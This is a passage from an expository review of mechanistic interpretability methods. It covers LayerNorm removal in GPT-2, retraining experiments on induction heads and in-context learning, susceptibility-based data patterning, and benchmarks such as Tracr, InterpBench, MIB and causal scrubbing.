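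Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in x, and γ and β are learned weights. If a constant replaces σ, components can no longer change the size of each other's effects on LayerNorm's output, and those effects add up.

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced σ, the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by, with a constant equal to its average value in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Replacing every σ at once ruined the model, and further training could not repair it. Replacing them one at a time, with a little training after each, worked. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one graphics processor.

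Measuring the effect of removing LayerNorm requires a comparison with a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, because the extra training itself can lower the loss. On text like the fine-tuning data, the loss was 3.095 for the original model, 2.966 for the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm, and 3.000 for the one without it. Removing LayerNorm therefore raised the loss by about 0.03 on this text, and by 0.05 on a broader collection called the Pile.

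Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to larger versions of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The earlier procedure did not work on the larger models, so they added a loss term that keeps σ similar at every position. On a filtered version of the Pile, the loss was 0.03 higher for GPT-2 XL, and 0.08 to 0.10 higher for the smaller models, than for the better of the original and the ordinary fine-tuned model. Longer training did not close the gap.

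The filter matters for GPT-2 XL because it removes sequences with tokens that never appear in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters. On the unfiltered Pile, the model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original model. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few sequences with enormous losses account for the difference in averages. The figure of 0.03 describes ordinary text well but leaves out inputs on which the altered model fails badly.

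Removing LayerNorm made one common analysis exact. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component's output adds to a logit by treating the final LayerNorm scale as fixed. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the true effect in the original model and 58% after ordinary fine-tuning. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero because there was no scale to hold fixed. The rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as one source of self-repair also can't occur in a model without LayerNorm.

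Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with exact patches on 480 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small and found errors of similar size with and without LayerNorm. Researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the errors, but most of the error must come from other non-linear steps, such as the attention softmax or the MLP neurons.

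The altered models also became overconfident. In the original GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters), a few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer make the predictions less certain. They raise or lower all the logits by about the same amount, which has no direct effect on the probabilities. But they also lengthen the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and the logits move closer together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 0, halving both logits reduces the first token's probability from 98% to 88%.

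This mechanism can't work when the scale is constant. Ablating the top three confidence neurons changed the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. The effect was also weaker after ordinary fine-tuning, so part of the reduction came from the extra training.

GPT-2 can therefore learn to predict ordinary text almost as well without LayerNorm, but the original model depends on it, including for adjusting its confidence. Heimersheim hopes that researchers can study the simpler model in place of the original, but leaves open how far the findings will transfer. Findings about the confidence neurons, for example, do not, so circuits found in the altered model still need to be tested in the original.

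## Retraining from scratch with one thing changed

Some structures may matter only while a network is learning. A network might need induction heads to start learning a task but later perform it with other heads. Ablating the induction heads in the finished network would then have no effect, and fine-tuning would start too late to show that they had mattered. Researchers can test for this by training a new network with a change that makes the structure harder to form, then checking whether the ability still develops.

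Induction heads are the main test case, because Olsson and colleagues argued that they cause most in-context learning.

### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues began their argument by observing that three changes happen together early in a language model's training. During a short period that researchers call a phase change, the loss drops sharply, several attention heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

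Two things that happen together may share a cause, so they also changed the architecture. Olsson and colleagues made the usual previous-token head unnecessary by letting each head mix the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key at j = s × key at j + (1 - s) × key at (j - 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. With this change, the improvement appeared in single-layer models, which otherwise lack it, and came earlier in deeper models.

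This is better evidence than the timing alone, because the researchers made matching easier and the improvement followed. But their measure covers every kind of token, and ordinary text contains so much repetition that a model that only learned to copy would also score well.

### Holding part of the mechanism fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input shows two labelled characters, then repeats one of them without its label, which the network must give. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so the network must find the matching character and copy its label. At first it only learned to guess between the two labels shown, which gives 50% accuracy. After a long plateau,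 accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point, and keeping only the strongest still gave about 98% accuracy. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network once for each head, with only that second-layer head switched on throughout. The network learned the task with any one of the heads, but more slowly than with all eight. The task therefore requires only one induction head, and the others mainly speed up learning. Ablating the finished network could not have shown this effect on speed.

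To explain the plateau, they used a method called clamping. From the first training step, the experimenters replace chosen activations with the values that a finished mechanism would produce, and gradient descent trains the rest. A small sum shows why this helps. Suppose a network computes y = a × b × c, the right answer is 1, and all three weights start at 0.1. With a loss of (1 - y)² / 2, gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

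(1 - abc) × b × c

This is about 0.01 at the start. Clamping c at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and clamping both b and c raises it to 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, then they all speed up together. If only one part is left to learn, the loss falls smoothly from the start.

Singh and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in their network by clamping different steps of the induction mechanism.

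| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
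| The first layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. Earlier work had mostly overlooked copying because it seemed easy, but they found that it can also delay the whole mechanism. Using more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and using more labels did the reverse.

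Singh and colleagues used a small artificial task whose answer always appears in the input. Their results explain when induction heads form, but can't show whether a model needs these heads to learn tasks where the answer isn't there to copy.

### Few-shot tasks with nothing to copy

In a few-shot task, the prompt gives a few examples and the model has to continue the pattern. For example, the model should complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Researchers call this task abstractive because the answer is not in the prompt. An extractive task, such as picking the first word from a list, has its answer in the prompt.

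*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* summarizes evidence by Yin and Steinhardt (2025) that induction heads matter less for few-shot tasks than function-vector heads, whose output carries the task that the examples demonstrate. But they also found signs that some heads start as induction heads and later turn into other kinds of heads used for in-context learning. If so, function-vector heads might depend on an earlier stage no longer visible in the finished model.

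The experimenters tested this possibility with a training method called HAPAX, named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. HAPAX leaves the text unchanged but excludes from the loss any token that a model could predict by induction, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat down", the second "cat" and the second "sat" are excluded because "The cat" and "cat sat" have occurred before, while "down" still counts. The model still receives the excluded tokens as input but isn't directly trained to predict them.

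They trained two 1-billion-parameter models from the same initial weights on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

Masking nearly a third of the tokens could have weakened the model in general, so the experimenters also trained a control with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, copying accuracy was 93.7% in the ordinary model, 93.5% in the control and 13.3% in the HAPAX model. The difference therefore came from which tokens were masked. The experimenters stopped training the control at that point to save computation, so we can't tell from it how random masking would have affected the final few-shot scores.

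### What survived without the copying practice

The experimenters tested both models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears in the examples by chance and a model can succeed by copying it. To prevent this, the experimenters also ran a version that excluded the right answer from the examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

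| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
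| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The overall scores are close in the standard version, but HAPAX scores much higher when the answer is excluded from the examples. This exclusion favours a model that avoids repetition. If the only labels are positive and negative, such a model can get the answer by elimination, whereas copying a label from the examples always gives the wrong one. HAPAX's accuracy on a task with these two labels rose from 17.4% to 36.8% when the right label was missing from the examples, which fits this explanation.

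The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer makes almost no difference to them. HAPAX did better on these tasks, although neither model could translate well. Its accuracy on abstractive tasks began to rise at about the same time as the ordinary model's, so weaker copying did not delay it. HAPAX did much worse on extractive tasks. It correctly picked the first of five words 17.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the ordinary model.

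HAPAX reduced copying but did not eliminate it. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point gave more than 80% of their attention to the token that induction would copy. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually. Six of the ten best-matching HAPAX heads made the right token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some copying also returned later in training. The HAPAX model's accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 and 66% below at the end.

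A patching experiment suggests one reason why some matching remained. The experimenters took the output of an early layer in the ordinary model at step 5,000, which contains information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. The highest matching score in the later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads may therefore have a slight tendency to match from the start, and other uses of previous-token information could be enough to reveal it.

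A stricter version of HAPAX also masked tokens that resemble a repetition, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Copying accuracy fell by 89%, but average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell as well, to 10.9% in the standard version. Either the remaining induction had mattered, or masking 52.5% of the tokens had removed too much of the training signal. A control with that many tokens masked at random could have helped separate the two explanations.

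The results also weaken the original evidence from timing. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the HAPAX model's in-context learning got worse during training, even though its abstractive accuracy was rising. When the experimenters compared only tokens that induction could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden improvement either, so the measure had mainly reflected copying.

A 1-billion-parameter model can therefore learn abstractive few-shot tasks without the usual sudden increase in induction heads. It is not yet known whether it could do so with no induction at all.

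### Giving a model more practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with copying exercises, each made of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens again. They added an exercise before each piece of ordinary text with a probability that fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero. Every model of a given size used the same amount of computation, and the researchers averaged the results over three seeds.

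The exercises made little difference on standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on the best mixture scored 24.3 and the one trained on ordinary text alone scored 24.2. On 19 simple few-shot tasks, the largest model trained on ordinary text alone was clearly better than those trained with exercises. The exercises also made all the models worse at predicting ordinary text, though the gap shrank as model size increased. Perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss) rose from 21.8 to 25.8 in the smallest model and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest. This may be partly because the exercises replaced some of the ordinary text in training.

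Sabry and Belz say that the exercises reliably increased induction activity, but their detailed results support this only for the two smaller model sizes, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers. Among the largest models, the one trained on ordinary text had earlier and stronger induction heads. Training on copying sequences backwards produced almost no heads that copy backwards at any size.

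They also ablated the strongest induction head or heads in each layer and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the simple few-shot tasks.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With exercises: induction heads | With exercises: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | -22.6% | +17.0% | -4.9% | +7.3% |
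| 0.5 billion | -14.6% | -4.2% | -10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | -19.5% | -4.0% | -14.5% | -2.6% |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained on ordinary text depend more on their induction heads, while the exercises create redundant ones. The raw performance drops support this at every size. But a fair comparison should subtract the effect of removing random heads, and at 0.5 billion parameters the model with exercises then appears more dependent. Removing induction heads was 14.1 points worse than removing random heads in that model, and 10.4 points worse in the ordinary one. Removing random heads improved the smallest model by 17%, which suggests that these measurements are noisy. The finding that extra copying practice did not improve few-shot learning is better supported than the explanation for it.

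### A structure that models did seem to need

Retraining can also provide evidence that a structure is necessary. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT-style models, which learn to fill in missing words. During training, some attention heads in these models suddenly begin to follow grammatical relations between words. The researchers interfered with this structure by adding a term to the loss. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* cites their work as a case where a sudden change in attention was necessary for a later grammatical ability.

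A penalty of this kind acts directly on the structure, but the network may learn to do the same computation another way. The first HAPAX experiments penalized the attention pattern of induction heads. When the penalty was applied to random sequences, the pattern survived in natural text. Applying it to the training text weakened the pattern, but the model learned to get the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. If an ability survives such a penalty, researchers should check that the mechanism itself has gone, and not only the pattern that usually identifies it. If the ability disappears, the penalty may have damaged something else.

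### Estimating the result without retraining

Testing many changes to the training data would take many training runs. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, propose a quantity called a susceptibility, which estimates how a part of a network would respond to a small change in the data.

They start from a probability distribution over possible weights, in which weights with a lower loss are more likely. Changing the training data changes the loss and so shifts this distribution. For a chosen component, such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in the overall loss when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. The susceptibility is

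χ = (1 / nβ) × (rate of change of the average of φ as h increases)

where h is the share of new data mixed in, n is the number of training examples, and β controls how strongly the distribution favours a low loss. Baker and colleagues show that this equals a covariance under the original distribution:

χ = -Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. A researcher can therefore estimate the susceptibility without training on the new data. They make small random changes to the trained weights, using gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards their original values, and record both quantities as the weights change.

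Suppose three altered copies of a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on one particular token by a further 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two sets of increases have a covariance of about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is about -0.0013. Once we subtract the head's average over all tokens, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, because changes that damage the head's work also damage that prediction. A positive value suggests that the head makes the prediction worse.

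In a transformer with 3 million parameters, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the effect of ablation on its loss. Susceptibilities therefore measure something different from ablation. Researchers have to train a model on different data to find out whether susceptibilities predict the effect of that change.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

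Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, ran such tests. They also turned the question around and asked which change in the data would produce a desired change in the network. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where dh lists the changes in the weight given to each kind of data, and dμ lists the resulting changes in several measurements of the network's structure. Now χ is a table of susceptibilities, with one row for each measurement and one column for each kind of data. To find the data that would produce a chosen dμ, they use

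dh = χ⁺ dμ

χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired result or, if no change does, comes as close as possible. For example, suppose there is one measurement and two kinds of data, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4. To raise the measurement by 1, we would change the two kinds of data by 0.12 and 0.16, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Changing only the first kind would also work, but would take a larger change of 0.33.

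Wang and Murfet first tried to control induction heads in the same 3-million-parameter model, which has two layers of eight heads. They split the table of susceptibilities into independent patterns, as singular value decomposition does with a weight matrix. The second-largest pattern linked the induction heads to tokens that complete a repeated pair. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the tokens most strongly linked to induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four seeds for each setting.

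Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, and giving them more weight made the heads form earlier and match more strongly. Models with normal weighting usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weighting often had three. These results agree with the prediction, but HAPAX selects much the same tokens with a simple rule about repeated pairs, so the test doesn't show that calculating susceptibilities gave any advantage.

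### Steering between two algorithms

The second test is more demanding because the right data were harder to guess. The network must decide whether a sequence of parentheses is properly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in an invalid order, so a network can get every training example right by either checking the nesting or comparing the two counts. Testing the network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because it will accept them only if it compares counts.

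To influence the choice, Wang and Murfet used the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient is

λ = -log₂[V(ε/2) / V(ε)], as ε approaches 0

If the loss is w² for a single weight w, halving ε shrinks the range of w with loss below ε by a factor of √2, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter around its minimum and λ = 1/4. Among solutions with the same loss, the probability distribution over weights gives more probability to the one with the lower λ. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds are n raised to the power of the difference in λ, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1.

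Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training sequences in networks that had already learned one rule or the other, looking for sequences that would raise the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other. They identified two types and wrote simple rules to generate more of each. "Almost nested" sequences would be valid without two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have opening and closing counts that differ by two, and for most of the sequence the running count of closing parentheses is higher than that of opening ones.

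They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data and tested them on the omitted sequences, where a network that checks the nesting would have an accuracy near 1 and one that counts would have an accuracy near 0.

| Training data | Average accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes had the predicted effect on which rule the networks learned. With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. This is surprising because one might intuitively expect near misses to teach a network about nesting.

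The explanation was only partly right, however. As predicted, the "almost nested" sequences raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution almost unchanged. The "almost equal" sequences were predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting solution, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered that of the nesting solution more. The networks still moved towards nesting because the difference between the coefficients changed in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of small changes.

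Neither test used the equation in its full form. For induction, the equation reduces to following one pattern in the table. For parentheses, the researchers used an approximation and then generated the sequences by simple rules. The theory also assumes that gradient descent tends to find solutions that have high probability under the distribution, which the researchers describe as a hypothesis.

### From the new network back to the old one

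The compute required limits how many of these experiments researchers can run. Each 1-billion-parameter model in the HAPAX study took 576 GPU-hours on A100s, and an informative comparison requires at least two such models. Wang and Murfet estimate that measuring susceptibilities in the induction test took about 500 times as much compute as training the small model, so trial and error would have taken less. They expect the method to compare better for larger models, because the compute needed for training should grow faster than the compute needed to measure susceptibilities.

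With few runs, chance can be hard to rule out. The main HAPAX comparison used a single seed. The published margin of error, about half a percentage point on the overall scores, covers the choice of test questions but not the differences between training runs. The gap between 19.5% and 20.6% could therefore be smaller than the gap between two ordinary models trained from different seeds. Two further seeds, run on different hardware, showed the same broad pattern in the induction heads and in the timing of abstractive learning. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where HAPAX scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0% in the standard version. In the parentheses task, networks trained on identical data learned different rules, so a single run can be misleading. Networks that learn modular addition can also learn different algorithms for it.

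A change to the training data rarely affects only its target. In the HAPAX study, the HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text at step 5,000 was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, largely because the HAPAX model predicted repetitions poorly. In the 3-million-parameter model, removing the weight on induction tokens also changed how heads responded to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. Tests that remove input features and retrain have a similar problem, because the new network learns from different data.

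Even a clean retraining result applies first to the new network and may not hold for the original. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy on few-shot tasks close to zero. In the HAPAX model, accuracy fell gradually as the experimenters ablated more of these heads. Both models developed function-vector heads that mattered for abstractive tasks, but the models evidently relied on their previous-token heads differently.

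The HAPAX model shows that a model can learn abstractive tasks with weak induction, but the ordinary model may still have used its induction heads while learning them. To investigate this, researchers could train several copies of the ordinary model from the same early checkpoint, start masking repeated pairs at a different point in each, and see when masking stops affecting performance on the abstractive tasks.

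## Testing the methods where the answer is known

For most trained networks, nobody has a correct explanation to compare a method's result with. Researchers therefore also test their methods on systems that were designed or trained to compute in a known way. Liu and Chen's planted pathways provided such a test for patching, and other studies use whole systems built for testing.

### Removing transistors from a chip

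*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari game console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and their wiring accurately enough for a simulation to run the console's original games.

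In the experiment most like ablation, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and checked whether the processor drew each game's first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Each transistor in the chip does a small part of some general job, such as adding two numbers. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games whose start-up code uses a certain instruction. Disabling a transistor that handles this instruction stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other two games working, but a fourth game might need the same transistor. The experiment correctly finds that Donkey Kong can't start without it, but a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude from the second row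 that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong and others to Pitfall.

Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. Some transistors switched on and off at a rate that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting brightness. Analyzing all the transistors together revealed patterns that matched the chip's clock and its memory read/write signal. These are real parts of the design, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

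Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too freely from a chip to a brain, and the same caution applies to neural networks, which nobody designs part by part. They also suggest that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers who study language models can come closer to this by using pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect. The chip study is therefore a stronger warning about ablations that test a broad ability, such as answering questions, than about ablations that use matched prompts.

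### Programs compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built transformers whose algorithms they had written themselves. Their compiler, *Tracr*, translates readable code into the weights of a transformer without any training. The code is written in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. An operation on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

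Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation could output.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP or attention head, using ready-made designs.
4. Assign these components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

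One example computes the proportion of "x" tokens so far, the same task as in Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer. An MLP layer writes 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, so the text "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the proportions. A method for finding circuits should identify only this MLP layer and this head.

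Sorting numbers takes more work because the model has to count, and attention heads only compute averages. To find a number's place in the sorted list, one head gives equal attention to the w numbers that should come before it and to a marker at the start of the text. The marker then receives x = 1 / (1 + w) of the attention, and an MLP layer recovers the count as w = 1/x - 1. If w is 3, x is 1/4 and the MLP layer outputs 3.

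Compiled networks are much simpler than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, they have no LayerNorm, and no two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover RASP programs from compiled weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the originals. The simple structure of the weights probably helped a lot, so this is weak evidence that the method would work on trained networks.

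Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream. The model that computes proportions worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting model was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compressed model seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the compressed model.

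Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum standard, because a method might succeed only because compiled models are tidier than real ones. Failing such a test doesn't always rule a method out either, since the method could rely on something that real models have and compiled ones lack.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) assigned each step of a known program to a head or MLP layer in a new transformer, then trained the transformer to respond to patching as the program would. In each round, they ran the program on one input, replaced one of its variables with the value from a second input, and made the corresponding replacement in the transformer. The loss penalized any difference between the program's output and the transformer's.

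This form of training already existed, but it doesn't test whether units that are meant to have no effect change the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three units, and only the first is meant to affect the total. If the units output 3x + 2, x and -x, the total is always right. Patching the first unit also gives the predicted result. With x = 1 and the first unit's value taken from x = 4, the total is 14 + 1 - 1 = 14. But patching only the second unit from x = 4 gives 5 + 4 - 1 = 8, when the answer should still be 5.

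Gupta and colleagues closed this gap by also patching the components that have no role in the program and penalizing any change in the output. Of their 86 transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs and one, with 6 layers of 4 heads, follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They trained the 16 models used in their main tests until both kinds of patch gave the right output on every validation example. In the layer they plotted, the distribution of weights was much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's was. Ablations also affected the new models' accuracy in a more natural way.

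They then tested methods that search for circuits automatically. One method, ACDC, tries removing each connection in turn and keeps those whose removal clearly changes the output. It did better than a method that learns which components to keep, although an earlier comparison of the two had been inconclusive. Edge attribution patching, the gradient estimate described earlier, did poorly in its basic form but came close to ACDC when it used integrated gradients.

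These networks are still simpler than language models. Each performs one task, which leaves little need for superposition. The researchers know which heads and MLP layers belong to the circuit but not how each one works, and in the indirect-object model they know only which whole layer does each step. Training also stops every other component from contributing to the computation, at least on the task's own inputs. Networks trained in the usual way have backup heads and other partial contributors, so it is harder to tell which components belong to a circuit.

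### A benchmark in which most answers are unknown

In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on one network of this kind and four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark has one set of tests for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

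A circuit-finding method scores every connection in the network. For the known circuit, the benchmark measures how well these scores separate the right connections from the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other models have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness instead. They keep the best-scoring connections at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, and calculate the average gap

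gap = average of |1 - faithfulness|

A gap of 0 means that the circuit matches the full model at every size. The table gives some results for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small, gap (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5, gap (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
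| The same, with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| The same, with gradients integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The same, with gradients integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that edge attribution patching with gradients integrated over inputs is the best method overall. But on the known circuit, it did no better than information flow routes, which only compares the vectors that components write and read, without intervening. Mean ablation gave much larger gaps than patching in GPT-2 small but a slightly better score on the known circuit. Exact patching had the smallest gap in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the known circuit.

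Faithfulness and correctness can therefore rank methods differently. The evidence is limited, because there is only one known circuit and even random scores missed the expected 0.5 by 0.06. Exact patching is also so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and it can miss joint effects because it tests each connection separately. But these results give little reason to assume that the method with the smallest gap has found the right connections.

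The variable tests compare ways of dividing up activations. One test involves trying to change a model's answer about a city's continent without changing its answers about the country or language. Averaged over layers, distributed alignment search succeeded in 75% of cases in Gemma-2, compared with 66% for choosing individual neurons, 64% for choosing features from a sparse autoencoder, and 48% for swapping the entire activation. On most of the tasks, autoencoder features were no better than neurons. Distributed alignment search has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the variable being tested. Liu and Chen's planted pathways are another reason to be cautious about its high scores.

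Low scores are just as hard to interpret. For two-digit addition, the benchmark tests whether methods can find a variable that records whether to carry a one. Every method scored about as well as chance in Gemma-2, and the best average in Llama-3.1 was 54%. The methods may have failed, or these models may add without such a variable. Telling which requires testing the methods on a model whose algorithm is known.

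Researchers later competed to improve on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did filtering out components whose effects were unstable. For finding variables, non-linear methods brought substantial gains. These gains may come partly from better descriptions of the models and partly from the extra flexibility of non-linear maps.

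### Causal scrubbing

A benchmark can show which methods tend to work, but a researcher with a new explanation of a trained model still has to test that explanation. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a way to do so. It is based on the idea that an explanation implies which activations a researcher can exchange between inputs without changing the network's behaviour.

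Suppose a network judges whether parentheses are properly nested, and a researcher believes that one head records only whether the opening and closing counts are equal. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a graph that gives the meaning of each important component. All other components count as irrelevant.
2. Choose a test input, such as "(())".
3. Choose another input for which the head should have the same meaning, such as "))((", which also has equal counts. Use the head's activation from that input.
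4. Replace the activations of the irrelevant components with those from a random input.
5. If the explanation also covers how the head gets its information, repeat steps 3 and 4 for the components that feed into it.
6. Compute the output, repeat the process for many inputs, and compare the average loss with the original.

A common summary is the share of the loss recovered:

(shuffled loss - scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss - original loss)

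The shuffled loss is the network's loss with its outputs matched to the wrong inputs. If the shuffled loss is 4, the original loss is 1 and the scrubbed loss is 1.6, the explanation recovers (4 − 1.6) / (4 − 1) = 80% of the gap between the shuffled and original losses.

Causal scrubbing can reject explanations that pass simpler tests. In the three-unit network from the start, setting h2 to zero never changes the output, which is consistent with the claim that only h1 matters. Scrubbing refutes this claim by replacing h2 with its value on a random input. When s is 0 and the random input is 1, h2 becomes 1 and the network wrongly outputs 1. This happens for one in four pairs of inputs.

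Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of induction in a small language model and of a network that checks parentheses. Lindner and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Olsson and colleagues' account of induction heads needs changes even for small transformers without MLPs.

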